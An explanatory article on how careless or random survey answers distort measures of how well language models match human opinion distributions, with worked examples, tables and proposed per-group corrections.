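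A related complaint is that models' answers vary too little, and careless survey answers can exaggerate this shortfall. In the worked question, attentive answers have a standard deviation of 0.60, but the observed standard deviation rises to 0.91 when a tenth of the answers are random. A model that matched the attentive standard deviation exactly would therefore seem to have about a third too little variety.

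Researchers could test both explanations by removing people who failed an attention check. If random answers had pulled the average human ratings toward the midpoint, removing them should move the averages away from it, and the averages farthest from the midpoint should move most.

### Training on the spread teaches the careless share

The same problem arises when distributions of human answers serve as training data. A soft label is the full distribution of annotators' answers to an item, whereas a hard label is only the most popular answer. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) argues that when annotators legitimately disagree, their distribution is itself the correct target, not a noisy estimate of it.

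They trained classifiers on three datasets, covering logical inference between sentences, politeness, and photographs of objects and animals. Soft labels reduced the divergence between the classifiers' predictions and the annotators' answers by an average of 32 percent, without reducing accuracy. The classifiers' uncertainty also corresponded more closely to disagreement among the annotators.

Their training measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, multiplies the human share for each option by the logarithm of the ratio of the human share to the model's share, then sums over all options. Its minimum is zero, reached only when the model reproduces the human distribution exactly. If the human data are (1 − ε)p + εc, a perfectly trained model therefore learns that same mixture. When careless answers are spread evenly over the K options, the model gives every option a share of at least ε/K,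 even one that no attentive person would choose.

KL divergence heavily penalises a model for giving no probability to an option that only careless respondents chose. On the polarised question described earlier, no attentive person chose the midpoint, but random responding put 2 percent of answers there. A model that exactly matches the attentive answers gives the midpoint zero probability, so its KL divergence is infinite, even though its total variation distance from the survey is only 0.05.

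Changing the measure does not solve the problem. Singh and colleagues warn that the reverse form of KL divergence, which weights each option by the model's share, would make a model choose the most popular answer and ignore the rest. That can happen when a model cannot represent the full distribution, but a model that can represent any distribution minimizes both forms by copying the data, including the careless answers. Training on individual answers has the same result, because on average it rewards a model for giving each answer as often as people did.

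Careless answers may also be unusually easy to learn. To predict what attentive people will say about a sentence, a classifier has to use the sentence's meaning, but careless people answer in much the same way whatever the sentence says. The classifier can account for them by adding the same small amount to its prediction for each option. Doing so will raise its score on further labels from the same dataset, so the 32 percent improvement does not show how much of what the classifiers learned was opinion.

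Other methods adjust a model's answers after training. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, used regression to convert the answer shares given by 15 models into those observed in three opinion surveys. This improved alignment by 16.3 percent on average, and one to ten example distributions were enough to improve it.

Suppose a model predicted the attentive answers to the worked question exactly. Each observed share would then equal 0.9 times the model's share plus 2 percentage points. A regression could learn this relationship from a single question, and applying it would improve the model's score while making its answers about attentive people less accurate.

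Carelessness explains at most part of the improvement that Kambhatla and colleagues found. Their score is based on earth mover's distance, and if a tenth of the survey answers were random, that would lower the score of a model that matched the careful answers exactly by no more than 5 points out of 100. When the researchers had sampled individual answers from the models, regression raised the average score from 64 to about 85, a gain far too large for carelessness alone to explain. When the models had stated their percentages directly, the score rose only from 80 to 85, a gain small enough that learning the share of careless answers could matter.

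In preference data, annotators choose the better of two AI responses. If every attentive annotator prefers a harmless response to a harmful one, but a tenth of the choices are random, 5 percent of the labels will favour the harmful response. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains that such labels are hard to identify because annotators legitimately differ, so an unusual choice is not necessarily a mistake. The effect on the finished model is also hard to trace, because developers pool the work of many annotators and often add data from other sources. The paper describes the exact relationship between annotation quality and a model's eventual alignment as unclear.

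### Predicting a survey or representing values

Whether a model should learn to reproduce careless answers depends on its purpose. If a researcher wants to know what next month's survey will report, the model should predict the observed distribution, because some of next month's respondents won't read the questions either. A forecast that left them out would predict too few "strongly disagree" answers and would mislead someone planning the sample size or checking whether a previous result is likely to recur. The prediction should also reflect how the survey recruits people, because an unscreened opt-in poll needs a different forecast from a probability sample.

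A model meant to represent people's values has a different target. Suppose a developer follows the distributional pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues described and trains a chatbot to give each answer about as often as the population does. If 1,000 users asked whether it is wrong to hurt an animal for fun, a model trained on the observed answers would tell about 58 of them that it is not wrong. About 40 of those replies would occur only because some respondents had not read the statement. A model trained on attentive answers would give that reply to about 20 users. Those replies would mostly reflect somebody's opinion, though whether the model should give them at all is a separate question about distributional pluralism.

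The attentive distribution still leaves out the careless people's own values, but adding their random ticks does not represent those values either.

Some projects have a purpose that fits neither description. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could reproduce a 2010 Korean experiment in which people said which instant noodles they would buy, and how many packets, under 12 promotions. A model that predicts the answers accurately will also reproduce the careless ones, which are of no use to a shop that wants to predict sales.

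In the experiment, no model predicted the number of packets as well as the pooled human distribution did when used for every promotion. The best model's average earth mover's distance was 1.47, compared with 0.64 for the pooled prediction. Careless answers could favour the pooled prediction because people who don't read a promotion respond in the same way whatever it offers, which makes the promotions look more alike. But if a tenth of the answers were careless, the differences between promotions would shrink by a tenth, which is too little to explain such a large gap.

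### Counting viewpoints instead of people

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how many of the reasonable viewpoints on a question a single response represents, rather than how well a model matches percentages. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a society treats as acceptable in public debate. A model that gave everybody the same balanced answer could get full marks on this benchmark and do badly on a distributional score.

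The researchers recruited 1,209 Americans to answer 60 questions on politics and personal values, with three questions for each person. Participants did three things for each question:

1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They rated, from 1 to 5, how well the responses of eight language models represented that view.
3. They voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

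The researchers used the votes to group people with similar opinions, and each group stood for one viewpoint. A response covered a viewpoint if that group's average rating of it was at least 4. The score is the proportion of viewpoints covered, and a weighted version weights each viewpoint by how many people hold it. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. A response that covered only the two held by about 61 and 5 percent of participants would score 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted.

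After adjusting for question difficulty, the models' average coverage was 0.39 unweighted and 0.48 weighted. If a viewpoint counted as covered when any of the eight models represented it, coverage would still be only 0.69, or 0.77 with weighting.

This design avoids the |λ − ε| problem because a model does not score higher by giving a fringe answer 2.9 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. Having to write a statement of 75 to 300 characters also makes it harder to take part without reading the question. But careless participants could still affect the score in other ways.

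People who carelessly agreed with every statement would have similar voting records, so the method could place them in a group of their own and create a false viewpoint. In the unweighted score, that group would count as much as the largest genuine one. The weighted score would reduce its influence, but would also reduce the influence of a small group of sincere dissenters.

Careless ratings also make it harder to reach the threshold of 4. Random ratings average 3, so if a tenth of a group's ratings are random, the attentive members must give an average of at least 4.11 for the response to count. The effect can be much larger in small groups. About 60 people answered each question, so a viewpoint held by 5 percent of them has about three raters. If two feel fully represented and give a 5, but the third carelessly gives a 1, the average is 3.67 and the response does not count. Poole-Dayan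 and colleagues found that the ranking of models was stable when they changed the threshold, but that does not test how careless participants affect small groups.

Viewpoint coverage is therefore less sensitive than a distributional score to a few percent of random answers, if the groups are real and large enough. It does not measure how common each view is, so anyone who needs to know that still needs a distributional score.

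### The comparison nobody has published

No published study appears to have scored language models against a distribution of human values both before and after removing careless respondents. In the nearest comparison, by Nakamura and colleagues, dropping three straight-lining crowd workers hardly changed the models' lead, but the task was classifying political texts.

Some projects remove careless annotators while collecting the data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a large dataset of preferences between AI responses. The researchers removed more than 350 annotators who had repeatedly failed quality or performance checks. Annotators had to explain their choices in their own words, and auditors rated the quality of the explanations. This check is sensible because an unusual choice can have a good explanation. But to measure how much the exclusions changed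 a model's score, researchers would also need the removed annotators' choices.

A survey with attention checks would be enough for a first test. Researchers could score the same models twice, first against everyone's answers and then against only the answers of people who passed the checks, with separate scores for consensus items and divided questions. If random responding affects the scores, models with concentrated predictions should score higher on the consensus items once the people who failed are excluded, and models with flatter predictions should score lower.

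When only the totals are available, researchers can add careless answers to the model's distribution. If that distribution is q, they compare (1 − ε)q + εc with the observed answers, where ε is the share of careless answers and c is their distribution. The difference for each option is then (1 − ε)(p − q), where p is the distribution among attentive people. A model that matches p exactly therefore has a distance of zero, and total variation ranks all models as it would against attentive people alone. Unlike subtracting careless answers from the survey, this method never produces negative shares. In training, developers can make the same adjustment to the model's answers before comparing them with the survey, so that the model itself learns p.

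The adjustment is only as accurate as the estimates of ε and c. If a researcher assumes that 5 percent of the answers to the worked question are random when the true figure is 10 percent, the exact model is still 0.035 from the survey, and a slightly flattened model will score better. Researchers should therefore report the scores for several plausible values of ε. If the ranking of two models changes within that range, researchers cannot tell from the survey which model better represents what people think.

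## Comparing groups that answered with different care

Researchers often compare a model with several groups, such as young and old people or citizens of different countries, to see whose opinions it represents best. If some groups answer more carelessly than others, the survey can show a false difference of opinion or hide a real one. The model can also look closer to one group than to another that holds the same views.

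### False gaps and hidden gaps

Suppose that in each of two groups, 2 percent of attentive people reject the worked question's statement about hurting animals. In the careful group, 5 percent of answers are careless, and in the careless group, 24 percent are. If the careless answers are spread evenly across the response options, 3.9 percent of the careful group and 11.1 percent of the careless group appear to reject the statement. With 500 people in each group, this 7-point gap would be more than four times its standard error, so it would be statistically significant even though attentive people in both groups reject the statement at the same rate.

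Groups could plausibly differ this much in their share of careless respondents. If careless people say yes half the time, answers to Pew's submarine question imply that 24 percent of opt-in respondents under 30 were careless, compared with 4 percent of those who were neither young nor Hispanic.

The false gap between two groups on any answer equals the difference in their shares of careless respondents, multiplied by the difference in how often careless and attentive people choose that answer. Here that is 0.19 × 38 points, or 7.2 points. The false gap is therefore largest on questions where attentive people mostly agree, and it is zero when careless and attentive people choose the answer equally often.

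If both groups are equally careless in the same way, the real gap between them is multiplied by (1 − ε), where ε is the share of random answers. For example, if 2 percent of one group and 12 percent of the other reject the statement, and a tenth of each group's answers are random, the gap falls from 10 points to 9. The ratio shrinks much more, because the observed shares are 5.8 and 14.8 percent. A group that is six times as likely to dissent appears only two and a half times as likely.

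When one group answers more carelessly than another, the survey can hide almost all of a real difference between them. If 10 percent of attentive people in the careful group and 2 percent of attentive people in the careless group rejected the statement, the survey would show 11.5 percent for the careful group and 11.1 percent for the careless group. If the 10 percent were 8 percent instead, the survey would show 9.6 percent for the careful group, wrongly placing it below the careless group.

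Two groups with the same share of careless respondents may still not be comparable if those respondents have different habits. Suppose a tenth of each group is careless, but the careless people in the first group agree with everything while those in the second tick answers at random. Even if the attentive people in both groups held the same opinions, apparent dissent would be 1.8 percent in the first group and 5.8 percent in the second.

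### Whom a model seems to represent

These errors also affect claims about models. The table shows the total variation distance from several models to each of the two groups with identical opinions on the worked question. For a model flattened by λ, the distance is again |λ − ε| × 0.7.

| Model | Distance from the careful group (ε = 5%) | Distance from the careless group (ε = 24%) |
|---|---|---|
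| Exactly right about attentive people | 0.035 | 0.168 |
| Always "strongly agree" | 0.135 | 0.268 |
| Flattened by 15 percent | 0.070 | 0.063 |
| Flattened by 30 percent | 0.175 | 0.042 |
| Uniform | 0.665 | 0.532 |

The model flattened by 30 percent is about four times as far from the careful group as from the careless one, so a researcher would probably conclude that it represents the careless group better. The exact model seems to represent the careful group better. Among the flattened models, the closer group switches from careful to careless at 14.5 percent flattening, halfway between the two groups' careless shares. Yet every model in the table is equally accurate about both groups, because the groups' attentive opinions are the same.

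### Models that favour evenly divided groups

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 43 language models on 25 census questions and also found that the models seem closest to whichever groups' answers are spread most evenly across the options. The models ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, and the census records covered about 3.2 million people. The researchers gave each model a question with lettered options, recorded the probability of each letter as the next piece of text, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1.

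The researchers first kept the options in the survey's order. The spread of a model's answers then depended very little on the question. A given model's answers had similar entropy on the question about sex, where the census population is split almost evenly, and on the question about giving birth in the past year, where nearly everyone answers "no". Larger models generally had higher entropy. Much of the difference between models came from their tendency to choose the letter A. When the researchers replaced the label "B" with "I", small models tended to choose "I" instead, perhaps because so many English sentences start with that word.

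To remove such preferences, the researchers averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. They used every possible order for questions with up to six options and up to 5,000 orders for longer questions, but no more than 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. This averaging left the purely pretrained models' answers almost uniform. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were not generally closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but it was nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

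In a comparison with the populations of the 50 states, each model seemed to best represent the states whose answers had the highest entropy. We would expect this from models whose answers are nearly uniform, because their distance from a state depends mostly on how far that state's answers are from uniform. The order of the states was also much the same across models, regardless of model size or training, so the ranking reflected differences between the states more than differences between the models.

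Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in opinion surveys, using about 1,500 questions with 60 American demographic groups and about 2,300 with 60 national populations. Alignment again rose with the entropy of a group's answers.

They did not show that carelessness caused any group's high entropy, and it probably had little to do with the differences between states, because the census questions are about facts and a more mixed population gives more varied answers. But random ticking also raises entropy, so a model whose answers are nearly uniform would seem to represent a careless group well for the same reason it seems to represent a diverse one.

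### Which Americans do models reflect?

The results offer a different explanation for a well-known finding in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared nine models with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. For each question, they divided the earth mover's distance between the model's and the group's answers by its largest possible value and subtracted the result from 1. They averaged these values over all the questions to get the group's alignment score.

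Models that were only pretrained best matched people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and high-income people. All nine models matched people over 65 and widowed people poorly.

Santurkar and colleagues suggested that the pretrained models resembled one another because they learned from similar internet text. For the OpenAI models, they pointed out that the high-scoring groups resembled the crowd workers who supplied the feedback, almost none of whom were over 65.

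Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked how evenly each group's answers on the same surveys were spread across the options. The answers closest to uniform came from people with low incomes among the income groups, moderates among the ideological groups, and Protestants and Catholics among the religious groups. People over 65 and widowed people were furthest from uniform in their categories. A pretrained model that answered almost at random would produce the same ranking of groups by similarity to the model, which is a simpler explanation for the ranking than the training text.

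The argument is less convincing for the models trained on human feedback. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggested that the shift in these models' answers towards those of liberal and wealthy people could be an artefact of the order and labels of the options. But Santurkar and colleagues had also changed the order of the options and reported that their results held. The reanalysis of the opinion surveys left out OpenAI's models because of the cost, so it did not test the models in which the shift had appeared.

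One of those models, text-davinci-003, typically gave a single option a probability above 99 percent. If such a model picks each group's most popular answer, it should best match the groups whose members mostly agree. Of all age groups, people over 65 gave answers that were furthest from an even spread across the options, but the model matched them poorly. It must often have chosen answers that were unpopular with them, which points to a real difference between the model's answers and their opinions.

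Careless answers probably don't explain much of the ranking for the pretrained models either. Pew recruits by mail, which lets in few bogus respondents. Ordinary lapses of attention may be more common, but if two groups held the same opinions and one gave 1 percentage point more random answers, that group's distance from a uniform model would shrink by only about 1 percent. Lower-income Americans probably do disagree with one another more on these questions. But in an opt-in survey, a similar ranking could come largely from careless answers.

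### Does the pattern hold in newer models?

All 43 models date from before 2025, and no study appears to have repeated the full test on the newest models. The evidence suggests that recent instruction-tuned models give answers that are too concentrated more often than too even.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) tested four small models from the Gemma and Qwen families on three surveys, including the World Values Survey. It divided the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match, so a ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's. Three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough training on survey answers, all four came close to 1. Careless answers also raise this ratio, because they make people's answers match less often. On the worked question,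 a model that matched attentive opinion exactly would have a ratio of 1.08 for the careful group and 1.47 for the careless one. But with 24 percent random answers on a five-option question, such a model's ratio could not exceed about 1.5, even if all attentive people agreed. The three models had higher median ratios than that, so their answers probably did vary too little.

Models that play a described person show the same tendency. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) paired 20 questions from Santurkar and colleagues with five personas each, and it reports that the answer was identical in all 50 attempts for 57 of the 100 combinations. A real individual would also repeat many answers, so this is a fault only if the persona is meant to represent a whole group. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) examined groups directly. In 40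 percent of the demographic subgroups in an American election survey, more than 95 percent of people gave the same answer to a question about abortion. GPT-4 and a Llama model with 405 billion parameters were that unanimous in 80 percent of subgroups.

With models like these, unequal carelessness would usually have the opposite effect from the one in the 2023 study. A model that gives the majority answer nearly every time would seem to represent careful groups better than careless ones, as the model that always chose "strongly agree" did.

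However, *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models placed all countries close together and near the centre on almost all six cultural scales. India would have been the best-represented country if the only measure were the distance between the models' answers and each country's own. The paper therefore also measured how far a model's answers for each country differed from that model's average across all countries. Without this check, a country whose average had moved towards the middle because of random answers would also seem better represented.

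*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of groups. It compared ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers asked each model every question 20 times and kept its most frequent answer. To score a person's agreement with a model on a question, they divided the distance between the two answers by the number of options and subtracted the result from 1. The models agreed more with richer and better-educated people, and less with religious people. Sweden had the highest average score and Bulgaria the lowest. Differences in the countries' demographic make-up did not explain the 0.09 gap between them.

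The researchers checked whether people's tendency to choose extreme answers could account for these patterns, partly by scoring an imaginary model that always picked the midpoint. They concluded that this tendency did not explain the main findings but might matter for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which often answered near the middle. An appendix shows the clearest link between extreme answers and low alignment for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large. Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large also had the two highest average scores. This might be expected, because the measure penalises distance and the midpoint is never very far from anyone's answer.

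Random answering probably cannot explain the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria. On these scales, someone who answered at random would score between about 0.55 and 0.76 on average, depending on how close the model's answers were to the middle. The models' averages for real respondents were between 0.58 and 0.75. Replacing every attentive respondent with a random one would therefore change a country's score by perhaps 0.2 at most, so a 19-percentage-point difference in carelessness would produce a gap of less than 0.04.

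Careless answers also have too small an effect to explain why models exaggerate differences between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the demographic details of real survey respondents. The gaps between groups were two to four times as large in the models' answers as in the human data. If all groups are equally careless, the measured human gaps shrink and an accurate model appears to exaggerate, but half of all human answers would have to be random for the model's gaps to look twice as large. In one case, political leaning explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent in the models' answers. If a tenth of the human answers were random, the true human figure would still be about 2 percent.

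The choice of questions could make false gaps more common. When Hu and colleagues tested predictions for specific groups, they chose the questions on which the groups' answers varied most. The models scored lower for these groups than for the general population, by 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice but only 1.2 points for those defined by gender. Choosing questions this way makes sense for a test of group differences, but it also favours questions on which unequal carelessness has created or widened a gap.

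### How much carelessness differs between groups

Countries appear to differ in how carefully people answer. In *Cultural Differences in Careless Responding*, Grau, Ebbeler and Banse (2019) used a short personality questionnaire to compare carelessness among 8,320 people in 34 countries. A country's level of carelessness was strongly correlated with its human development, gender inequality, individualism and power distance (the extent to which people accept that power is unequal). Among individuals, carelessness was correlated with education and personality.

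Researchers also use these traits to explain differences in values. A study might conclude that people in individualist countries agree more on a moral question when the countries differ only in how carefully people answered. The comparison by Wightman and colleagues also found differences by education and country, so it would be worth repeating with a measure of carelessness, although random answers are unlikely to explain its largest gap.

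Measures of carelessness can be unfair to some groups. People in some cultures may favour extreme answers, the midpoint or agreement even when they read every question. Grau and colleagues found that these habits overlapped somewhat with carelessness, though a statistical analysis separated them. Giving socially desirable answers was different, because a person has to read a question to know which answer will make a good impression.

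*The Response Entropy Index* (Tawa, 2021) compared several measures of carelessness on both performance and cultural bias. The index it proposed measures how evenly a person uses the options on a scale. Such a measure could flag a sincere respondent who seldom uses the ends of the scale. If that habit is more common in one country, the researcher will overestimate ε there and then remove too much of that country's disagreement.

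### Correcting each group separately

Analysts should estimate ε separately for each group, preferably with several factual checks that work equally well in every language and country. They should also look at how people who failed these checks answered the other questions, since careless people may agree with everything in one country and choose the midpoint in another.

Applying the same treatment to every group is not enough. The table shows the effect on the two groups that each have 2 percent attentive dissent, assuming careless answers are random and attentive people always pass the check.

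| Treatment | Careful group | Careless group | False gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 11.1% | 7.2 points |
| Drop people who fail a two-option check | 3.0% | 7.2% | 4.2 points |
| Drop people who fail a five-option check | 2.4% | 4.3% | 1.9 points |
| Subtract noise from both, assuming ε = 14.5% | −2.2% | 6.2% | 8.4 points |
| Subtract noise using each group's own ε | 2.0% | 2.0% | None |

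The same check leaves more noise in the careless group because more of its members pass by luck. Using the average ε for both groups widens the false gap, because subtracting the same amount from each leaves the gap unchanged and dividing both results by 0.855 then enlarges it. Only correcting each group with its own estimate of ε removes the gap.

Estimating ε separately for each group requires large groups. If 12 percent of a group of 200 fail a two-option check, the best estimate of ε is 24 percent, but with sampling error alone the true value could be anywhere from about 15 to 33 percent. The corrected share of dissenters in the careless group would be 6 percent at the lower value and negative at the higher one, so an analyst could not tell from a group this small whether the groups disagree.

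Researchers could make the results less sensitive to errors in ε by counting people as dissenters only if they both reject the statement about hurting animals and agree with its reverse-worded version. Someone answering at random would meet both conditions 16 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the original statement alone. A straight-liner would never meet both. If the attentive dissenters answered both statements consistently, the two groups would show 2.7 and 5.4 percent dissent before any correction.

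To compare a model with several groups, an analyst also needs to divide each distance by that group's (1 − ε). This is because adding a group's careless answers to the model's distribution, as described earlier, multiplies the model's distance from attentive people by (1 − ε). This factor doesn't affect how models rank against one group, but it does affect comparisons between groups. For example, the model flattened by 30 percent would be 0.200 from the careful group and 0.160 from the careless one. After the division, both distances are 0.21.

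Analysts can test whether a ranking of groups is stable by resampling the respondents in each group many times, estimating ε again each time, and counting how often the order stays the same. They should repeat this with different assumptions about where the careless answers fall. If two groups often swap places, analysts cannot tell from the data which one the model represents better.

Researchers should also rank the groups by their distance from a model that gives every answer equal probability and from one that always chooses the midpoint. If either produces the same order as the real model, the real model's ranking may reflect only how spread out each group's answers are. Repeating the comparison with only people who passed the checks can help show whether that spread comes from careless answers or sincere disagreement.
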